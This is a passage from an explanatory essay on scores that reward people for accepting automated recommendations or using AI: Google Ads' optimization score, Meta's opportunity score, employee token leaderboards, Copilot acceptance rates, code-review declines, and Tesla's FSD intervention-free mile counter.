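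Software could help planners judge their overrides by showing the expected result of each choice before they confirm it. Zara's tool did something similar by recalculating the revenue forecast whenever a manager changed a recommended price, but franchise managers overrode more than half of its prices in winter 2010. They may not have believed the forecast, or may have cared more about clearing stock.

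## Google Ads: a score that rises when recommendations are applied

Zara built its pricing tool to sell its own clothes, so bad recommendations cost Zara money. Google, by contrast, advises other companies on how to spend their money with Google. Its Google Ads service sells advertising in search results, on YouTube and on other websites, largely through automated auctions. The software suggests changes to each customer's campaigns and gives the customer's account an optimization score.

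### How the score works

According to Google's *About optimization score*, the score estimates how well an account "is set to perform", on a scale from 0% to 100%. Google updates it in real time, using the account's statistics and settings, the estimated impact of the available recommendations and the advertiser's recent responses to them. The score measures how the account is set up, so an account could score 95% and still lose money.

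Some recommendations fix problems, such as duplicate keywords (the search terms that trigger an ad). Others suggest raising the budget or letting Google's software set the bids. Beside each one, Google shows an uplift, which is how many percentage points the score would rise if the advertiser applied it. Advertisers also see the score while building a campaign, as Google's *Optimization score and recommendations in campaign construction* explains.

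Google infers what an advertiser wants from how they bid. An advertiser who sets a target return on ad spend (sales value divided by advertising cost) will get suggestions for selling more at a similar return. If the advertiser has not chosen an automated strategy of this kind, Google takes the goal from the strategy it would recommend.

Suppose an agency runs the advertising for a bicycle shop whose account scores 60%. Google recommends removing duplicate keywords, for an uplift of 8 points, and raising the daily budget, for an uplift of 13. The agency removes the keywords, and the score rises to 68%. The shop cannot afford a larger budget, so the agency dismisses the second recommendation, and the score rises to 81%. The remaining 19 points are for recommendations the agency has not dealt with. These numbers are invented, but Pierrick Voulet, a Google engineer, adds uplifts to a score the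 same way in his slides for developers (*Deep Dive*). In practice, uplifts can overlap, because applying one recommendation may make another unnecessary.

Google states that an account's score can reach 100% "by applying or dismissing all recommendations". Jyll Saskin Gales, who worked at Google for six years, writes in Search Engine Land's *The truth about Google Ads recommendations (and auto-apply)* that both choices raise the score by the same amount. In her view, the score measures whether advertisers are reviewing their recommendations. An advertiser who loses points by ignoring a recommendation can regain them by dismissing it, so the score doesn't purely measure adherence.

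Rejecting a suggestion may take more work over time, though. Google's *Apply or dismiss recommendations* says a dismissed recommendation can return after a set period that varies by type. If the budget suggestion came back, the shop's score would presumably drop to 68% until the agency dismissed it again.

Advertisers can also turn on a setting that lets Google apply some types of recommendation without asking each time. Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* describes a queue where they can review and dismiss upcoming changes. With the setting on, an advertiser who does nothing accepts the changes instead of leaving the account as it was. Google promises that automatic application won't increase the budget, but the permitted types include new keywords and changes to the target cost per sale, which can lead a campaign to spend more of its existing budget.

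Gales advises unticking every box, though she thinks Google has pushed the feature less recently. In *Struggling with a Low Google Ads Optimization Score*, Ronia, who writes for the advertising-software company Optmyzr, sees more pressure in 2026 to accept Google's suggestions in general. These include the winning versions of experiments, which Google now applies by default.

### The 70% requirement for agencies

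Many businesses hire agencies to manage their advertising. Google awards qualifying agencies a Partner badge to display on their websites, lists them in a directory and lets them offer advertising credit to new clients. Agencies therefore have their own reason to care about the score Google gives their clients' accounts.

In February 2020 Google announced that the badge would depend partly on a minimum optimization score, which it soon clarified was 70%. Google stated in a Google Ads notice that dismissing recommendations would "not count toward the account optimization requirement", according to Search Engine Land's *Big Google Partners program changes are coming*. Google later repeated that it would evaluate the score without dismissed recommendations, in a clarification quoted by Search Engine Roundtable.

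Agencies complained, and the pandemic delayed the new rules. In February 2021, Google announced that partners could reach a 70% score by either applying or dismissing recommendations (Google, 2021). It also kept the minimum that an agency's clients must spend at $10,000 in 90 days, dropping a plan to double it. The revised programme started in 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Google finally launches revamped Partners program*, so the stricter version never took effect.

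Some advice to advertisers, such as Seer Interactive's *How to Use Optimization Score to Stay Ahead of Your Competition*, still says that only applied recommendations count towards the badge. The guide is undated but probably old, because it lists the score for display advertising as "coming soon" and Google's current help page already includes display campaigns. Google's current requirements explicitly let agencies apply or dismiss recommendations, and Google confirms in its answers to partners that both raise the score.

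The bicycle shop shows how much the change mattered. If it were the agency's only client, the agency would have these scores:

| What the agency does | Current rule | Rule announced in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies both recommendations | 81% | 81% |
| Removes the keywords, dismisses the budget increase | 81% | 68% |
| Dismisses both | 81% | 60% |

Under the 2020 rule, the agency in the middle row would have missed the badge by two points because its client couldn't afford to spend more. In the acceptance-threshold model, the score loss *s* would have equaled the value of the badge. If the agency had applied the budget increase, it would have received the badge and its client would have paid for the extra spending. Under the current rule, the agency can dismiss the increase without losing points.

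The 70% requirement now seems easy to meet. When the programme started, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that most partners already met it and that more fell short on staff certification than on the score. Google checks the score daily and gives agencies that fall below 70% some time to recover.

### The agencies' objections and Google's reply

Agencies also objected to the recommendations themselves. In Search Engine Land's *Optimization scores, recommendations and their impact on Google Partner agencies* (2020), many complained of poor keyword suggestions and of bidding strategies that did not fit their clients' goals. Justin Freid of the agency CMI/Compas pointed out that Google's staff have targets for getting clients to spend more and adopt new features, so he assumed some recommendations were self-serving. Greg Finn's agency, Cypress North, gave up its Google Partner badge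 and designed a "ClientPartners" badge for agencies that put clients' results ahead of an advertising platform's profit.

In January 2019, Google's partner programme was already offering agencies points, exchangeable for sweatshirts and mini-fridges, for putting more client accounts on automated advertising. Kirk Williams, who runs a small agency, objected in the MarTech article *Google Partners Program incentives should include actual client goals* that agencies earned no points for meeting a client's target. He did not oppose automation, and suggested that advertisers enter their goals in Google Ads so that Google could base its rewards on them.

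Google responded to complaints about the score partly by stressing that agencies can choose which recommendations to apply. It tells partners that it does not require a score of 100% because clients "may have nuanced requirements or multiple goals", and asks them to send feedback when they dismiss an irrelevant recommendation. It also maintains that it shows recommendations because it expects them to improve results for the customer's goals. In 2020 a spokesperson called the score "one of the best signals" of whether campaigns reach the right customers.

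Ginny Marvin reported the agencies' complaints as a journalist in 2020 and later became Google's liaison to advertisers. In that role she has said that the score does not affect the ad auction and that some recommendations may not be relevant, but that higher scores go with better results on average.

Agencies can dismiss recommendations, which answers most of the objection to the 70% rule. But Google reserves a higher tier, Premier Partner, for the top 3% of participating companies in each country. It ranks them partly on how much their clients' spending has grown and on the share that goes to products other than search advertising. An agency that wants to reach this tier still has a reason to accept a budget increase, even though dismissing it would raise its score just as much.

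### The seller's conflict of interest

Google writes the recommendations, decides how many points each is worth and earns more when advertisers spend more. Gales agrees that Google wants people to spend more, but points out that its interests often match those of advertisers, because an advertiser who gets no sales will eventually stop paying. Gales adds that recommendations began as an internal tool for Google's sales staff, who could leave out any that made no sense for a customer.

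Google's interests conflict with the advertiser's when extra sales cost more in advertising than they earn. Google has reported that advertisers who raised their score by 10 points got 10% more conversions, meaning sales or other actions the advertiser wants. Andrew Goodman, the founder of the agency Page Zero Media, noted that this figure leaves out cost, which could have risen by 10% or even 25%. Suppose the bicycle shop makes $20 on each sale before advertising costs, and pays $1,000 for advertising that brings 100 sales. Its profit is $1,000. If conversions rise by 10% and the cost by 25%, the shop makes 110 sales but pays Google $250 more, and its profit falls to $950.

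*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a similar tension in the bids that platforms suggest to advertisers. If the suggestion is too low, the campaign may run too little and the platform loses revenue, while one that is too high may put the advertiser off. The guide concludes that the best suggestion for the platform uses up the whole budget by the end of the campaign, but an advertiser might prefer to have some money left.

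Google also controls what the settings do. *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026) describes a change to automated bidding on 17 August. Campaigns that are short of budget now keep closer to their target cost per sale, even if they had been paying less. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 target that had been paying $5 per sale moves towards $10. At $10 a sale, a daily budget of $100 buys ten sales instead of twenty. Advertisers can prevent this by lowering the target, but the change makes any recommendation to raise a target more consequential.

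None of this proves that Google skews the points in its own favour, but outsiders cannot easily check because Google holds the data and makes the estimates. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) identified the same credibility problem in the tools that platforms offer for measuring whether advertising works, and reported no known systematic outside audit of them.

### Do higher scores bring better results?

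Google published the 10% figure in *Optimization score now includes Shopping campaigns* (2019) and a 15% figure in 2024. The 10% is an average for advertisers whose scores rose, which does not show that the rise caused the improvement. Goodman suspected that it might mostly reflect badly neglected accounts, where almost any attention would help. Google's marketing site, Think with Google, also describes a test in which an advertiser called Champ Study got more conversions at a lower cost by applying recommendations. But Google sells the ads and chose the example, so it is weak evidence about the average customer.

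Optmyzr, which sells software for managing Google advertising, conducted the largest outside study. Hopkins's *Does Optimization Score Affect Google Ads Performance* compared 17,380 accounts. Accounts scoring 90% or more had a 186% higher return on ad spend than those below 70%, and they paid the least per conversion. But accounts below 70% had the highest conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a conversion.

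Hopkins doesn't claim that the score caused the better returns. A careful account manager will probably both clear the recommendations and run better advertising. Ivitskiy (2026), in *The Score-Rank Gap*, reduced this problem by comparing campaigns within the same account, where the owner and usually the manager are the same. He ranked 6,071 campaigns from about 30 accounts by score and by result. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The median correlation was 0.05 for click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, and −0.05 for conversion rate.

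Ivitskiy, who runs an advertising practice, admits that his campaigns' scores may have been too similar to show a clear pattern, since half were between 74.6% and 97.1%. He also did not test cost per conversion or return on ad spend, the measures on which Hopkins found the clearest advantage. Both results could therefore be right. A high score may be a fair sign that someone is managing the account but useless for deciding which campaign to fix.

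Neither study randomly assigned advertisers to apply recommendations, so neither shows whether the bicycle shop should accept one. Research on ad strength, a different Google grade, gives some reason for caution. Ad strength rates search ads whose headlines and descriptions Google's software can combine in different ways. Jarboe (2026) reports Brad Geddes's analysis of more than 5,900 accounts in *Google Favors High Ad Strength RSAs, But Lower-Rated Ads Convert Better*. Highly rated ads appeared more often, but lower-rated ads in which the advertiser had fixed some of the text in place often converted better.

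### How advertisers respond

Only 5.5% of the accounts in Hopkins's study had accepted Google's recommendations, although 68% scored at least 70%. At least 62% of all accounts must therefore have reached 70% without accepting any. Some advertisers may have made the suggested changes by hand, which would not count as acceptance in the data. If the accounts belonged to Optmyzr's customers, as seems likely, their managers may also have been more sceptical of Google than most.

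Hopkins found the best results in the 333 accounts that had accepted recommendations and scored at least 90%. People most often accepted suggestions for repairs, such as adding missing parts of an ad. These findings are at least as consistent with people choosing the good advice as with a general benefit from following Google's recommendations.

The badge does seem to make some agencies watch the score. Georgi Zayakov, a consultant quoted in the study, usually ignores the score "unless we are about to lose our Google Partner Badge". He reports that raising the budget could add 13 points for some of his smallest accounts, and that using one of Google's most automated campaign types would add over 10 for gambling clients, even though it makes no business sense for them.

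Less experienced advertisers may respond differently. Gales describes business owners who see a score of 60%, panic and click "Apply all", and clients who email their agency to ask why the score is falling. An agency may find it quicker to accept a harmless suggestion than to explain to a client why it rejected it. No study appears to have counted how often either happens.

### Meta's opportunity score

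Meta introduced a similar grade for advertisers worldwide in 2025. Meta's *Opportunity Score and Recommendations* describes a scale from 0 to 100, with each recommendation worth points according to how much Meta expects it to help. The recommendations include bigger budgets, AI-generated backgrounds and letting Meta choose the audience. Redding (2025) writes in *Unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the Marketing API* that Meta bases the score on how many recommendations an advertiser implements. Neither document mentions points for dismissing a recommendation, so Meta's score, as Meta describes it, is closer to an adherence metric than Google's is.

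Redding calls the recommendations "experimentally proven", but warns in a footnote that even a high score "does not reflect or guarantee" an account's performance. According to Social Media Today, Meta also says that advertisers who adopted recommendations saw their cost per result fall by a median of 12%. Like Google's figures, this one comes from the company selling the advertising.

A new Meta campaign also has a related campaign score, which starts at 100 if the advertiser keeps the default settings and falls when they override Meta by turning off many of its automated features (Loomer, 2025, *Opportunity Score and Campaign Score Explained*). Loomer, who trains advertisers, sees the opportunity score as a way to "gamify" good practice and thinks it is worth checking, especially when results are poor. In his own example, he still turned off three of Meta's settings and accepted the lower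 score.

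## Meta and Amazon: ranking employees by how much AI they use

The scores Google and Meta give advertisers depend on how the advertisers respond to recommendations. Several technology companies have ranked their own staff by how much AI they use, regardless of what they do with the answers. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of text about four characters long, which AI companies use to measure and bill usage. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that a request of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. AI agents use far more because they resend most of their earlier work to the model at every step.

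### Meta's "Claudeonomics" board

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of employees' AI use on the company's intranet. The leaderboard, named Claudeonomics after Anthropic's AI model Claude, covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens, an average of roughly 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

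The board closed two days after the report. A notice on the page described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and gave the data leak as the reason for closing it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked.

Accounts differ on whether a high token count helped anyone's career. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. According to Long's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese report on an internal memo, Meta also tracked token use as one of hundreds of measures in its performance system. In the September memo, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that a Meta spokesman called this a clarification, saying Meta had always judged people on their contributions. Some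 employees remembered it differently. Meta could have tracked token counts without using them in reviews, but employees who did not know that still had a reason to raise theirs.

### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times reported in May that some employees were running needless tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to increase their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the leaderboards would not affect their evaluations, but several believed managers looked at the rankings anyway, according to National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use*.

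Later that month Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard named after its coding assistant, Kiro. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff the board had begun with "good intentions" but had increased costs, and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told the Financial Times that employees had built the board to raise awareness of AI and that it was never an official tool. An internal announcement said instead that the board had closed because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI.

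Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. One admitted that they had started cheating after managers complained about how little they used AI. These explanations can all be partly true, since a leaderboard may get people to try a tool and then tempt them to use it wastefully.

Amazon's ranking also gives developers a reason to keep using AI after they meet the weekly target, which can take just one request. At the medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied, employees had to send 200 queries a month. Of those who used the assistant, 95% sent 220 or fewer, and 12% sent exactly 200.

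### Raising the count

Some people inflate their numbers only to avoid standing out. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes a new Microsoft employee who feared being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it build features only to throw them away, and used it for jobs that were quicker by hand. At Salesforce, engineers could see what their colleagues spent on AI, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average, which would keep rising if everyone did this.

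Token counts are a weak measure of output even when employees don't inflate them. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026). In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers at the 90th percentile of token use used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

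Some of that spending may still have been useful. In a company survey, technical staff reported using agents for research, planning and other work besides coding in nearly nine out of ten cases. Such work may never produce a commit, so it can look the same as waste in the data.

### Using AI more and checking it less

None of this shows that employees became more willing to accept bad output. The Microsoft engineer who threw away whole features was using AI more while rejecting everything it produced. Overriding AI can even raise a token count. A developer who dislikes an agent's code and asks for another version adds to the count, whereas accepting the first version or fixing it by hand would add nothing. In the acceptance-threshold model, the score loss *s* therefore applies to working without AI rather than to rejecting its suggestions.

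A usage metric could still reduce checking indirectly, by encouraging developers to produce more code than people have time to read. One Meta engineer told Gergely that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, by developers who seemed to care more about volume than quality. This is one person's impression, and developers under pressure to finish more work might have been just as careless without a leaderboard.

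### Acceptance rates for coding assistants

Dashboards for coding assistants come closer to measuring overrides. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types, and the developer can accept or ignore each suggestion. Employers can track how their developers use Copilot on a dashboard that GitHub moved out of its trial phase in February 2026 (*Copilot metrics is now generally available*, 2026). One chart shows the percentage of suggestions that developers accept.

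This acceptance rate is an adherence metric. GitHub tells managers that a rising rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness", while a drop may mean that the suggestions fit poorly or that something is interrupting people's work. GitHub does not mention in its guidance that the rate could also rise because developers are checking the suggestions less carefully, or fall because they are checking them more carefully.

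Many developers may never see their own acceptance rate, since GitHub gives access mainly to administrators and billing managers. The rate could still affect them if a manager acted on it. Employers can export data on individual users, and GitHub suggests looking for those who interact with Copilot but rarely accept its code. These users might need training or have good reasons to reject the code.

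GitHub also sorts users into groups by how they use Copilot. A developer who asks it questions every day but applies none of its edits can be placed in the lowest group, "passive users". GitHub explains that this label does not mean inactivity, but a manager who sees only the chart might not realize that.

No published study appears to have tested whether showing developers their acceptance rate makes them accept worse code. The rate also covers less of the work as agents do more of it, because agents write changes directly into files instead of offering suggestions one at a time. The developer's main chance to override an agent comes when someone reviews the finished code.

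### An order to double output

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can comment on, reject or approve before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year, a target that measured output rather than AI use or agreement with AI.

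He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

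Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

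Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than code written by people. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer from first review to merging. The decline in review seems to come more from a shortage of time, as with the targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme, than from growing trust in AI.

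The study cannot show that the target caused this shortage. Output barely changed when the company announced the target and rose only as individual developers began to use AI, so the amount of code might have grown just as much without a target. The company also chose to send more work through automated review and approval, which explains some of the missing human checks.

### What a revert rate can miss

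When a change causes trouble, programmers can revert it by submitting another pull request that undoes it. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and less thorough reviews may leave more faults unnoticed. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. Developers also often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it, especially when other code already depends on it. And code can work correctly but be so hard to understand that every later change takes longer.

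The researchers looked for some of these repairs. Within a week of an AI-written pull request being merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same collection of code than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The researchers could not tell from the data whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. For a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

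The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays the same. If 2% of changes go wrong and the company makes three times as many changes, its customers face three times as many faults.

### Code review at other companies

Human reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests received 36% as many human review comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024. Those without detected AI use received 46% as many. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, but the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

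The analysis did not cover whether these organisations set targets for AI use, so it cannot show what such targets add. It does suggest that the company He and colleagues studied was not an isolated case. Comments per line may also fall for harmless reasons, such as AI writing longer code to do the same job.

Developers describe a similar strain. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. But only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in about the same way as other pull requests, and 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were needlessly large or complex. In another survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower.

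Only Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, directly link the problem to pressure from managers. They analysed developers' online discussions and concluded that letting developers decide when to use AI would reduce the unchecked, low-quality output caused by management-driven adoption. But online discussions probably overrepresent people with complaints, and they can't be used to measure how common the problem is.

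### Do leaderboards help people learn?

The main defence of these metrics is that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, makes this argument in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), although he also criticises Amazon's leaderboard.

The medical-device company provides some support. Only 14.8% of its employees had tried the AI assistant in the month before the company required them to use it. By the end of the first month under the requirement, 46% had tried it, and two months later 59% had. The rule applied to everyone at once, so Gong and colleagues cannot tell how many would have tried it anyway, but such a sudden jump is hard to explain without the requirement.

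When some branches halved the 200-query target, the number of useful queries did not fall significantly, and the number with the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5 per person a month. This suggests that employees did not need the higher target to keep practising. Under the lower target, 25% of users exceeded it by more than a tenth, compared with 5% under the higher one. A modest target may therefore be enough to get people started, with less waste.

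Practice does seem to matter for programmers. In He and colleagues' study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. But productive developers also have more occasions to use AI, so the later growth may partly reflect how productive they already were.

Shopify, an online-shopping company, had an early leaderboard that Gergely considers a success. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the heaviest users what they were using the tokens for, which would have made pointless use embarrassing. If someone's spending suddenly jumped, software cut off their access until they confirmed that the increase was intentional. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

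### What the companies measure now

Many companies encouraged AI use, then limited it when they saw the cost. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has also set limits.

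In its September memo, Meta told managers to look at the quality and speed of engineers' work and the difficulty of the problems they take on. By then, agents were helping with 93% of the company's code changes, so Meta had little reason to keep pushing people to use them. Amazon adopted a metric called "normalised deployments", which heise says measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, while the Miami Herald says it counts code that ships rather than tokens.

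Counting shipped code instead of tokens makes it harder to earn credit for a feature nobody wants, but it may put more pressure on reviewers, because a developer earns nothing for code that a colleague sends back. The company in He and colleagues' study also counted finished work, and its figures looked excellent while the share of pull requests that drew a written human comment fell by almost half. The researchers recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can ship without human review, and to track the code that nobody reads any more.

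## Tesla: counting miles since the driver last took over

A driver may have only seconds to correct a car's mistake, whereas programmers can undo a faulty change after approving it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways while the driver watches. Since May 2026, many Teslas have shown drivers how many miles FSD has driven since they last took over.

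FSD is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla states in *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, that the driver must always "be prepared to intervene when required". A cabin camera and steering-wheel sensors check for inattention, and the car slows to a stop if the driver ignores a series of warnings.

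Drivers still need to take over. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's owner's manual, they may have to do so on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports one driver's account of a car that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train.

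### From a safety grade to a streak

In 2021 Tesla began grading customers' driving from 0 to 100 and used this Safety Score to decide who could try an early version of FSD. Drivers with a score of 100 got access first, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Starts FSD Beta Rollout To Drivers With Top Safety Scores*. Hard braking lowered the score even when it was the right thing to do. Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quotes a driver who said he was improving his score by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light. Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving* reports that Consumer Reports testers who tried to avoid hard braking coasted through an intersection or failed to stop fully for a pedestrian.

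The score graded how people drove by hand, so these drivers were not overriding an AI. But they put off braking to protect a number, which critics fear the new counter will also encourage. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* explains that the company has since stopped penalising hard braking at yellow lights the car detects. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* describes owners who still pursue a perfect 100 even though they no longer need it to use FSD, which looks like value capture.

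The current version also rewards people for using FSD. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives this formula for the combined score on the app's main screen:

Combined score = (share of miles on FSD × 100) + (share driven by hand × score for driving by hand)

Every FSD mile counts as 100, regardless of how well the software drove or the driver supervised it, so the combined score partly measures how much the driver uses FSD. A driver who scores 80 by hand gets a combined score of 85 by using FSD for a quarter of their miles, and 95 by using it for three quarters.

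The score hardly penalises takeovers, though. Tesla ignores hard braking in the first five seconds after FSD disengages, so a driver can take over and brake sharply without losing points for it. Drivers do lose points if FSD shuts itself off because they ignored its warnings. The formula implies that one such shutdown on an otherwise perfect day would cut the score for driving by hand from 100 to about 97.

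In April 2026 Tesla announced an app for the car's touchscreen that shows how much of a person's driving FSD has done and how many days in a row they have used it. heise online's *Tesla* notes that the statistics apparently left out how often drivers took back control. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* raised the concern that the streaks would encourage people to use FSD where they shouldn't. Drivers could take over as often as they liked without breaking such a streak.

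The counter that arrived in May gave drivers a reason not to take over. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), drivers can see the distance FSD has travelled "without an intervention", and the app keeps their longest run. The notes also include the warning "Do not become complacent."

Tesla does not define an intervention in these notes, and other accounts differ slightly. Tesla Oracle's report on the new counter lists taking the wheel, braking, and accelerating to escape a dangerous situation. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026) lists braking, wrenching the wheel and cancelling navigation. A prominent owner, quoted in Basenor's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026), says that only a takeover while FSD is driving resets the count, so parking by hand in a garage after FSD has finished does not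 affect it.

In June Tesla added confetti animations for long streaks. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* reports animations for 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles.

| Metric | Introduced | What raises it | What lowers or resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Score | 2021 | Smooth, cautious driving; in the current combined score, also FSD use | Hard braking, tailgating, speeding and similar behaviour; ignoring FSD's warnings until it shuts off |
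| Daily streak | April 2026 | Using FSD on consecutive days | Presumably a day without FSD |
| Miles without intervention | May 2026 | Each mile on FSD | Braking or steering while FSD is driving |
| Milestone animations | June 2026 | Reaching set totals on the mile counter | A reset of the mile counter, after which the driver must start again |

Tesla's release notes list the counter under v14.3.3, on 17 May, but some articles date it differently. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* associates it with FSD v14.2, and Teslarati with v14.3.4 in June. The confusion is understandable because v14.2 had introduced running totals of miles driven by FSD and by hand in 2025, while v14.3.4 added the animations, which Tesla did not mention in its release notes, according to Sina Auto's *游戏化体验，特斯拉最新版 FSD 可解锁行驶里程庆祝动画！* (2026).

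### The question after a takeover

Just before Tesla introduced the counter, it made takeovers slightly more troublesome. Tesla had long asked drivers on screen why they had taken over, but the message disappeared after a few seconds if they ignored it. In late April, with v14.3.2, the message began to stay on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. At one point it blocked the navigation and climate controls. Some drivers found they could clear it by pressing the microphone button twice, which sent Tesla an empty recording.

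The choices at that point were "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" and "Critical". Version 14.3.3 changed them to "Navigation", "Parking", "Critical" and "Other". The answers help Tesla's engineers find out what the software gets wrong. But the message appears when a driver may most need to watch the road, and several owners told Electrek that they tapped any option to get rid of it.

In the acceptance-threshold model, the message adds to the effort of overriding, although a driver in a hurry is unlikely to think about it beforehand. Tesla could also use the answers to let a streak continue after a takeover marked "Critical", so that drivers wouldn't lose their streak by avoiding a crash. However, drivers would then have a reason to mark every takeover "Critical", which would make the data unreliable.

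### Why a long count might delay a takeover

Suppose a Tesla approaches stopped traffic a little faster than its driver would like. The number on the counter doesn't change the chance that the car will brake in time. But a driver who cares about the streak would lose much more by braking at 5,000 miles than at 5, so they may need a stronger doubt before they intervene.

The model also implies that a score matters less when the stakes are high, so hardly any drivers who expected a crash would let the car keep driving to save a streak. The counter is more likely to affect drivers who think the car will probably handle the situation, because waiting then seems to carry little risk.

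Drivers also choose when to take over, which the model leaves out. At 60 miles an hour a car travels 88 feet (27 metres) every second, so a driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake has 176 feet less in which to stop. If the car does brake, the driver keeps the streak and may wait as long next time.

As soon as the counter appeared, Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester quoted by Tesla Oracle, said that in his opinion it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". He urged drivers not to make a bad decision to protect a streak. The animations could add to the pressure near a milestone. A driver at 990 miles has an extra reason to delay taking over. Stack Overflow members similarly voted more as they approached a badge.

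### David Moss's 20,000 miles

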